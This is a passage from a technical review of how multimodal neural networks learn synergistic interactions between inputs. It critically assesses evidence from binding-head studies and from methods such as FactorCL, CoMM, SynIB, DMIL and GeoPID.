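In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence of an interaction. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B a strip of panels, each containing a letter inside a shape, and asked for the letter in a particular shape, such as the star.

To answer, the model first has to find the correct panel. Suppose there are two panels, one with a star and one with a heart, in either order. If the star is on the left, "star" refers to the left panel and "heart" to the right. Swapping the panels reverses both locations. The correct location is the XOR of the request and the layout, so it can't be determined by an additive score.

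Attention can match a word to an image panel because it multiplies queries by keys. For example, the word "star" could produce a query of 1 and "heart" a query of −1, while a panel with a star has a key of 1 and a panel with a heart has a key of −1. The product is then 1 for the matching panel and −1 for the other, whatever the order of the panels.

Gandikota and colleagues found that the model does something like this. They took two runs with different images and different questions and copied parts of the attention heads' activity at the shape word from one to the other. They chose the heads on separate examples and got these results:

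- Copying the queries of eight heads changed which shape the model looked for. In 81.0% of cases, it gave the letter inside the other run's shape, using its own image.
- Letting eight heads read the other image's keys changed the layout. In 83.1% of cases, the model looked for its own shape but chose the panel where that shape was in the other image.
- Copying both made the model choose the other run's panel in 95.0% of cases.

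So the queries carry the request, and the keys carry the layout. Most of these heads belong to a group of 16 "binding heads" in layers 15 to 21 of the model's 36. Copying the outputs of all 16 also moved the answer to the other run's panel in 85.9% of cases, compared with at most 0.1% for random heads from the same layers.

Other heads, mostly in layers 19 to 23, then carry the location to the last position. Blocking these heads' attention to the text left the model's answer unchanged in only 7.8% of cases, compared with 99.8% for random heads. A third group of heads uses the location to read the letter directly from the image. A single answer can therefore use both of Salazar and colleagues' routes, with the location passing through the text and the letter coming directly from the image.

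Gandikota and colleagues found the same types of head in Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, and report that the mechanism also works for natural photographs and other languages. In the example with two panels, the request and the image have one bit of synergy about the location. Once the binding heads have written the location at the word "star", a decomposition of the model's states would count that bit as unique to the text, even though the request alone doesn't reveal the location.

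## Why is synergy hard to learn, and can training increase it?

A network can miss synergy because one input is enough to get most answers right, or because it memorises the few examples that need both inputs. Many image-and-text models also start with training that rewards only the information that the image and text share. Researchers have designed several remedies, and most raise accuracy. But only CoMM and SynIB have clear evidence that the network computes an interaction, and in both cases it comes from artificial data.

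### The easier input takes over

Gradient descent changes a network in proportion to its remaining error. Suppose a network names the animal in a video by adding a score from the picture to a score from the sound. If it gives the right answer a probability of p, the usual loss sends an error signal of strength 1 − p to both parts. At first p is 0.5, so the signal is also 0.5. If the picture part learns faster and raises p to 0.98 on its own, the signal drops to 0.02 and the sound part learns 25 times more slowly, even if sound would help with blurry clips.

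Researchers call this modality competition, after a 2022 paper by Huang and colleagues. Kleinman and colleagues cite related work by Weiyao Wang and colleagues (2020), on networks that rely on the picture and neglect the sound, and by Nan Wu and colleagues (2022), on networks that learn different modalities at different speeds.

If competition matters, two networks trained separately should sometimes beat one trained on both inputs. *Information-Theoretic Decomposition for Multimodal Interaction Learning* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches. The table shows accuracy in percent, with the paper's own method, DMIL (discussed below), in the last column.

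| Dataset | Inputs | Joint training | Separate networks, combined at the end | DMIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D (emotions) | Video and sound | 72.6 | 74.9 | 77.0 |
| Kinetics-Sounds (actions) | Video and sound | 85.1 | 85.9 | 86.7 |
| UCF101 (actions) | Images and motion | 79.3 | 83.6 | 85.0 |
| MOSEI (sentiment) | Video and text | 79.4 | 79.2 | 81.1 |
| VQA 2.0 (questions) | Image and text | 67.7 | 58.0 | 70.1 |
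| CLEVR (questions) | Image and text | 62.7 | 58.4 | 63.1 |

Separate networks perform better on the first three datasets, as we would expect if joint training leaves one part undertrained. They perform clearly worse on the two datasets of questions about images, where the right answer depends on an interaction.

### Rare examples and memorisation

Competition explains why a network neglects an input, but it doesn't fully explain why it fails at XOR. Neither input alone reduces the error on an XOR example, so the error signal stays strong. In *SynIB*, Kontras, Gagaleska and colleagues (2026) used artificial data to test what goes wrong. In 45% of examples only the first input gave the answer, in another 45% either input did, and the remaining 10% were XOR.

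After ordinary training, the network got 94.4% of all test examples right but only 50.1% of the XOR examples, which is chance. Yet the XOR examples produced the strongest learning signal of the three groups, and the changes they produced in the network didn't conflict with those from the other groups. The network had memorised the XOR examples it trained on, since its error on them fell to zero while its error on new ones rose.

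This is plausible because the network must find the right feature in both inputs before either is useful, and with few examples, memorising accidental details may be easier.

A second experiment by Kontras and colleagues does show competition. Every example was an XOR example, but during training one input also contained a clue that correlated with the label. When this clue was strong enough, the network relied on it, and its accuracy fell to chance on test data, where the clue was useless. So an easy input can stop a network from learning an interaction when both would help with the same examples. Kontras and colleagues conclude that networks generally settle on such shortcuts before they can learn synergy, but their first experiment suggests memorisation instead.

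The distinction affects which remedy to choose. Many existing methods balance the modalities by slowing down the faster one or strengthening the slower one, but a network that uses both inputs may still only add them up. Kontras and colleagues tried four of these methods on real datasets and found inconsistent gains on examples that single-modality networks got wrong.

### Why matching images with text keeps only what they share

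Another cause lies in how many models begin their training. Multi-view learning treats two inputs as two views of the same thing. In co-training, a method from the late 1990s, two classifiers each see one view, and each supplies labels for the other to learn from. This works only if either view is enough to find the label. Liang, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Factorized Contrastive Learning*, state this assumption, called multi-view redundancy, as

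I(X1;Y|X2) ≤ ε and I(X2;Y|X1) ≤ ε

for some small ε. In PID terms, U1 + S and U2 + S are both close to zero, so nearly all the information about the label must be redundant.

Contrastive learning, the method behind image-and-text models such as CLIP, builds on the same idea. It takes a batch of photographs with their captions and trains two encoders to pick out the right caption for each photograph. If f(x1,x2) measures how well a photograph and a caption fit, the loss for one pair is

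−log [exp f(x1,x2) / Σ_k exp f(x1,x2,k)]

where the sum runs over the captions in the batch. The best possible score is log [p(x2|x1)/p(x2)], plus a term that depends only on the photograph and doesn't affect the choice. It therefore depends only on which photographs and captions occur together.

Suppose each photograph shows a cat or a dog, either on a beach or in a forest, and the caption names only the animal. An encoder trained to match photographs with captions does equally well whether or not it records the place. If the later task is to name the place, that information is unique to the photograph, and training did not reward the encoder for keeping it.

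In the XOR task, the caption names an animal at random, so p(x2|x1) equals p(x2). Every caption fits every photograph equally well, so encoders that output the same vector for all inputs score as well on the objective as any others. The bit of synergy depends on both animals, but the objective doesn't reward the encoders for recording either one.

*What to align in multimodal contrastive learning?* (Dufumier, Castillo Navarro and colleagues, 2024) states as a lemma that multimodal contrastive methods can learn only redundant information under the redundancy assumption. These methods may also miss some of it. For example, in the task of telling whether a person is speaking, lip movement and speech are independent, so the encoders learn nothing from matching them, even though the Bertschinger definition gives 0.311 bits of redundancy.

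Contrastive encoders can keep unique information even though their training objective does not reward it. Liang and colleagues prove that contrastive learning loses this information, but their proof assumes that the encoders keep nothing about the label beyond what the two inputs share. In their experiment with artificial data, standard contrastive encoders still held about 4 bits of information on the features unique to each input, compared with about 12 bits on the shared features.

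### FactorCL: separate terms for shared and unique information

Liang and colleagues' remedy, FactorCL, trains four representations instead of two. One pair should capture what the inputs share about the label, and the other what each adds:

- shared: I(X1;X2) − I(X1;X2|Y)
- unique to X1: I(X1;Y|X2)
- unique to X2: I(X2;Y|X1)

Nobody can calculate these amounts exactly for images or text, so FactorCL raises a lower bound on the information it should keep and lowers an upper bound on the information it should drop. When there are no labels, it uses altered copies of the inputs, on the assumption that the alterations preserve what matters for the task. For example, if a caption compares a car to a cheetah, FactorCL may flip the photograph but shouldn't crop out the highway, because the highway suggests speed.

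The three terms mix synergy with redundant and unique information. The shared term equals R − S, and the other two equal U1 + S and U2 + S. In the XOR task they come to −1, 1 and 1 bits, so an ideal version of FactorCL would keep both animals but count the synergistic bit as unique to each input.

FactorCL kept 7 to 8 bits of unique information per input in the test with artificial data, instead of about 4. This is independent evidence for the part of the method that concerns unique information. When both methods used labels, FactorCL detected sarcasm with 69.9% accuracy, compared with 52.8% for a standard contrastive method.

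This 17-point gain can't come from an interaction if the test used only a linear classifier, as Liang and colleagues describe. Each of the four representations comes from a single modality, so a linear classifier applied to them produces an additive score. A model can therefore improve this much on a task that people associate with synergy without combining the inputs.

### CoMM: matching whole pairs

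Dufumier and colleagues' method, CoMM, first passes both inputs through a shared transformer, which outputs a single vector. Training then works as follows:

1. Make two altered versions of the same pair, for example by cropping and recolouring the images, and compute their vectors Z′ and Z″.
2. Compute a vector Z1 with the second modality hidden and a vector Z2 with the first hidden.
3. Train the network to recognise that Z′ and Z″ come from the same pair. This should preserve all four parts of the information.
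4. Train it to match Z1 and Z2 with both Z′ and Z″. This should preserve R + U1 and R + U2.

The theory assumes that the alterations preserve exactly the information the later task needs. Even if this holds, the objective rewards keeping the inputs to an interaction rather than computing it. In the XOR task, a vector that lists the photograph's animal and the caption's animal identifies the pair perfectly without computing their XOR.

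Dufumier and colleagues used pairs of artificial images to test whether CoMM's network combines its inputs. A fixed code linked ten textures to ten colours, such as stripes to red, and the task was to say whether the texture of the first image matched the colour of the second. They froze the network and trained only a linear layer on its output. CoMM reached 71.9%, where chance is 50%.

No texture or colour by itself makes a match more likely, so a linear layer trained on additive features should stay at chance. CoMM's success is therefore good evidence that its transformer had computed an interaction. When Dufumier and colleagues replaced the transformer with linear layers, accuracy was 50.0%. It was also 50.0% when they altered only one image or left out cropping for one, so the success depends heavily on how the images are altered.

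The same test is less fair to older methods. A network with two separate encoders usually passes their outputs side by side to the linear layer, so the score is just the sum of a term from each encoder. The network would then fail even if the encoders had recorded every texture and colour. Training encouraged this to some extent, because all the training pairs followed the code, which made texture and colour useful for matching. A more flexible classifier would show whether the information was missing or just not combined.

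In training without labels on real data, CoMM's largest gain over FactorCL was 16.3 percentage points, on the MOSI sentiment dataset. But Kontras and colleagues found that only 2.5% of MOSI's test examples were misclassified by every one of their single-modality networks. So the gain more likely came from better use of each input than from synergy.

### Reconstructing one source from another

Kleinman and colleagues suggest changing the training task to reduce competition. Unrelated frames early in training hurt their video transformer much less when it first learned to fill in hidden patches of both frames and was fine-tuned to classify actions only in the final 20 epochs.

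Reconstruction was expected to force the network to relate the frames, since a patch hidden in one may be visible in the other. Fine-tuning only slightly changed how much the network's units relied on one frame versus the other, so the network hadn't simply relearned everything at that stage. However, reconstruction uses no labels, so this network also avoided the confusing labels that the original network received while the frames were unrelated.

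Reconstruction also rewards information that the sources share or that helps predict a source's own missing parts. If a photograph and a caption are independent, like the two inputs to XOR, neither helps to reconstruct the other, so reconstruction doesn't train the network to compare them.

### SynIB: a penalty for confidence

SynIB, the method by Kontras and colleagues, changes the objective of the final task. The network learns to predict the label from complete inputs, but it also makes predictions with parts of one modality replaced by noise, and pays a penalty if it remains confident:

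loss = error on complete inputs + λ · KL(prediction with one modality corrupted ‖ reference)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the prediction is from a fixed reference distribution, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. One version of SynIB corrupts random features. In another, a small helper network finds the features that a single-modality predictor relies on, and SynIB corrupts the rest. Any confidence that remains then comes from clues in a single modality, and the penalty discourages that confidence.

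On the artificial data with 10% XOR examples, accuracy on those examples rose from 50% to 87% with random corruption and 89% with the helper network. An additive score can get at most three of the four XOR combinations right, or 75%, so the network must have learned an interaction. This accuracy is stronger evidence than the penalty could provide, because a network that only adds up a light and a siren also becomes less certain when the siren is missing. A network could even learn to recognise the noise and make less certain predictions whenever it appears.

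For real data, Kontras and colleagues measured accuracy on the test examples that every single-modality network got wrong. SynIB with the helper network beat the best other method on these examples by 3.0 percentage points for Hateful Memes, 3.6 for humour and 7.8 for sarcasm. Over the full test sets, the differences were 0.3, −0.9 and 3.8 points.

The largest gain, 7.8 points, rests on very few examples. The sarcasm dataset has 690 clips, and 12.7% of the test clips were in the difficult group. Even if Kontras and colleagues had tested all 690, the difficult group would contain only 88 clips, and the gain would amount to about seven of them. If they held out a fifth of the clips for testing, the gain would be one or two clips. A correct answer on a difficult clip also doesn't prove that the network combined its inputs, since a new network may just process the words better.

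They also built a dataset that should require both inputs. They took clips from CREMA-D, replaced the sound in some with a voice expressing a different emotion, and labelled these clips "ironic". SynIB detected the ironic clips better than the strongest balancing method did, with an F1 score of 21.7 compared with 17.6 in one setting.

But an additive network can solve this task. It can give one point to the emotion the face expresses, one point to the emotion the voice expresses, and always 1.5 points to "ironic". If the face and voice agree, their emotion wins with 2 points, and if they disagree, "ironic" wins because each emotion has at most 1 point. This works because the emotions are also possible answers. If the only answers were "ironic" and "not ironic", the network would need an interaction between face and voice.

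### Building a part for each kind of information

Some designs give each kind of information its own component. *I2MoE* (2025) describes a mixture of experts, a network that runs several smaller networks and weights their predictions. It has one uniqueness expert per modality, one redundancy expert and one synergy expert. During training, the network also runs with one modality masked at a time. The redundancy expert should give similar outputs with and without the mask, while the synergy expert's outputs should differ. Another network sets each expert's weight for each example.

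A large weight on the synergy expert doesn't show that it combines the inputs, because its output only has to change when either modality is missing, and a sum of one score per modality also meets that requirement. *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) extends the design by giving the experts image patches and words instead of one summary vector per modality. This helps locate what an expert responds to, but testing for an interaction would still require recombined inputs.

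DMIL, the method in the last column of the table above, splits each modality's features into those that can predict the label on their own and a remainder that can't. It divides the predictive features into shared and unique components, and builds a synergy component from the two modalities' remainders. It trains the components first in stages and then all together, and a gating network weights their predictions for each example.

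This arrangement suits XOR, where no feature is useful alone, better than it suits tasks where the same features are useful both alone and in combination. For example, when a question asks whether the dog or the cat in a photograph is asleep, the same features of the photograph help predict the answer without the question and are also needed to combine the photograph with the question. DMIL has to assign such features to either the predictive part or the remainder.

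DMIL beat joint training on all six datasets in the table. Yang and colleagues measured synergy as the share of test examples that the full model got right and both single-modality models got wrong. With DMIL, this share rose from 9.5% to 11.4% on VQA 2.0 and from 7.5% to 9.7% on CLEVR. But on CLEVR, the share rose by 2.2 points while overall accuracy rose by only 0.4. Either DMIL did worse on the other examples, or its single-modality predictions were weaker, which would raise the share without any new interaction. Using the same single-modality models for every method would show which explanation is right.

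### Reweighting examples with PID

A large model that already exists can also train further on selected examples. Fang and colleagues used their decomposition to choose them. For each question, they estimated the share of information that is synergistic (SR) and the share that is unique to the text (SC). They also calculated the "fusion potential", FP, which is how much uncertainty remains with the better single input minus how much remains with both, or zero if this is negative. The score is

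GapScore = (1 − SR) · (1 − SC) · FP

Questions with the highest text-unique share count as language shortcuts and get a weight of 0.5. Among the rest, those with the highest GapScore get a weight of 3, and the others get 1.

The score is meant to find questions where the model could combine image and text but doesn't yet. In practice, it probably favours questions where the text narrows down the options and the image settles the answer. In this method, the image alone usually seems to give no information, so synergy and FP are both roughly the information that the image adds to the text. Suppose the model is certain of its answer to a four-option question when it has both inputs, which makes 2 bits in total. The score is 0 if the text alone gives none of this information, because SR is then 1, and also if the text alone gives all of it, because FP is then 0. The score is highest when the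 text alone gives a third of the information.

Fang and colleagues scored 3,000 training questions from MMBench and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, training only small components added to the last fifth of its layers. The table compares equal weights, the PID weights and a control that chose questions by how much removing the image affected the model. Accuracy is in percent and information in bits.

| Measure | Equal weights | Chosen by removing the image | Chosen by PID |
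|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 89.1 | 89.6 | 90.2 |
| MMStar | 62.0 | 63.0 | 64.3 |
| POPE | 87.2 | 87.8 | 88.5 |
| MMMU | 54.0 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| PMC-VQA | 53.0 | 52.9 | 52.7 |
| Synergy on MMStar | 1.20 | 1.24 | 1.36 |
| Text-unique information on MMStar | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

The gain on MMStar is unlikely to be chance. Its 95% confidence interval is 1.4 to 3.2 points over equal weights and 0.2 to 2.4 points over the image-removal control. Choosing questions by PID therefore did slightly better than a simpler method.

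The rise in synergy is weaker evidence. Synergy made up 67.5% of the total before and 73.9% after, so the total rose from about 1.78 to 1.84 bits. About 0.10 of the 0.16 bits of added synergy corresponds to a fall in the information that the text alone seems to give. Giving less weight in training to questions that the text answers would make the model less confident without the image. The method counts this as synergy even if the model handles text and image together as it did before. Fang and colleagues say they haven't shown that higher synergy caused the better accuracy.

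POPE provides a more independent test, because neither input alone helps much. Accuracy on POPE rose by 1.3 points, and by 1.9 on questions about objects that often appear in similar scenes. This suggests the model became a little better at matching words with images.

The method didn't work for every model. LLaVA-OneVision-7B gained 1.5 points on MMStar, and its synergy rose from 1.00 to 1.10 bits. Gemma3-12B lost 1.9 points on MMStar and 5.2 on MMMU, with synergy almost unchanged at 0.20 and 0.21 bits. Fang and colleagues suggest that reweighting can strengthen a model's joint use of image and text but can't create it. Gemma3 may also have lost useful knowledge when training gave less weight to questions it could answer from the text, which would fit the larger loss on MMMU.

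### GeoPID: amplifying the image without retraining

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOPID*, change a model's internal states while it answers, without training it further. They find the main directions in which the vectors at the text positions vary, remove these from the vectors at the image positions, and take up to 32 of the main directions that remain. These form the "vision-unique" space. At one layer, they then multiply the part of each image vector that lies in this space by 1 + α and leave the rest unchanged:

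V ← V(I + αGGᵀ)

Here the rows of V are the image vectors, I is the identity matrix, and the columns of G are the vision-unique directions. For each of 22 models on each of 14 benchmarks, Kim and colleagues used 100 labelled questions to choose the layer and α, then tested on other questions. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.63% relative to its original value.

Most of the gain came from three models in one family, ViGoRL. With a fixed rule for choosing the layer and α, these three gained an average of 30 percentage points, while the other 19 gained an average of 0.8. One ViGoRL model gained 91.2 points on one benchmark, so it can't have scored more than 8.8% before. It may have scored that low because its answers weren't in a usable form, and the change may have fixed that rather than improved how it used the image.

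The gains by type of question leave the same doubt. Accuracy rose by 9.6 points for questions that need both text and image, and by 4.2 for those that mainly need the image. But it also rose by 3.5 points for questions that the text alone can answer, where more visual information shouldn't help much.

"Vision-unique" also has a different meaning in GeoPID than in PID. If a photograph and its caption both identify a dog, the information is redundant, even if the model stores it in one direction for the image and another for the text. GeoPID would count the image's direction as vision-unique. It measures synergy by comparing how much the model's states reveal about the answer with the right image and with a wrong one, but a wrong image removes unique information as well as synergy. The measure was almost the same for questions that need both inputs (3.55) and those that mainly need the image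 (3.56).

Amplifying the image could help a model combine it with the question, or it could just give the image's own score more weight. Kim and colleagues' accuracy figures don't distinguish these two effects. Running the model on the same images with different questions, before and after amplification, would show whether the interaction between image and question grew.
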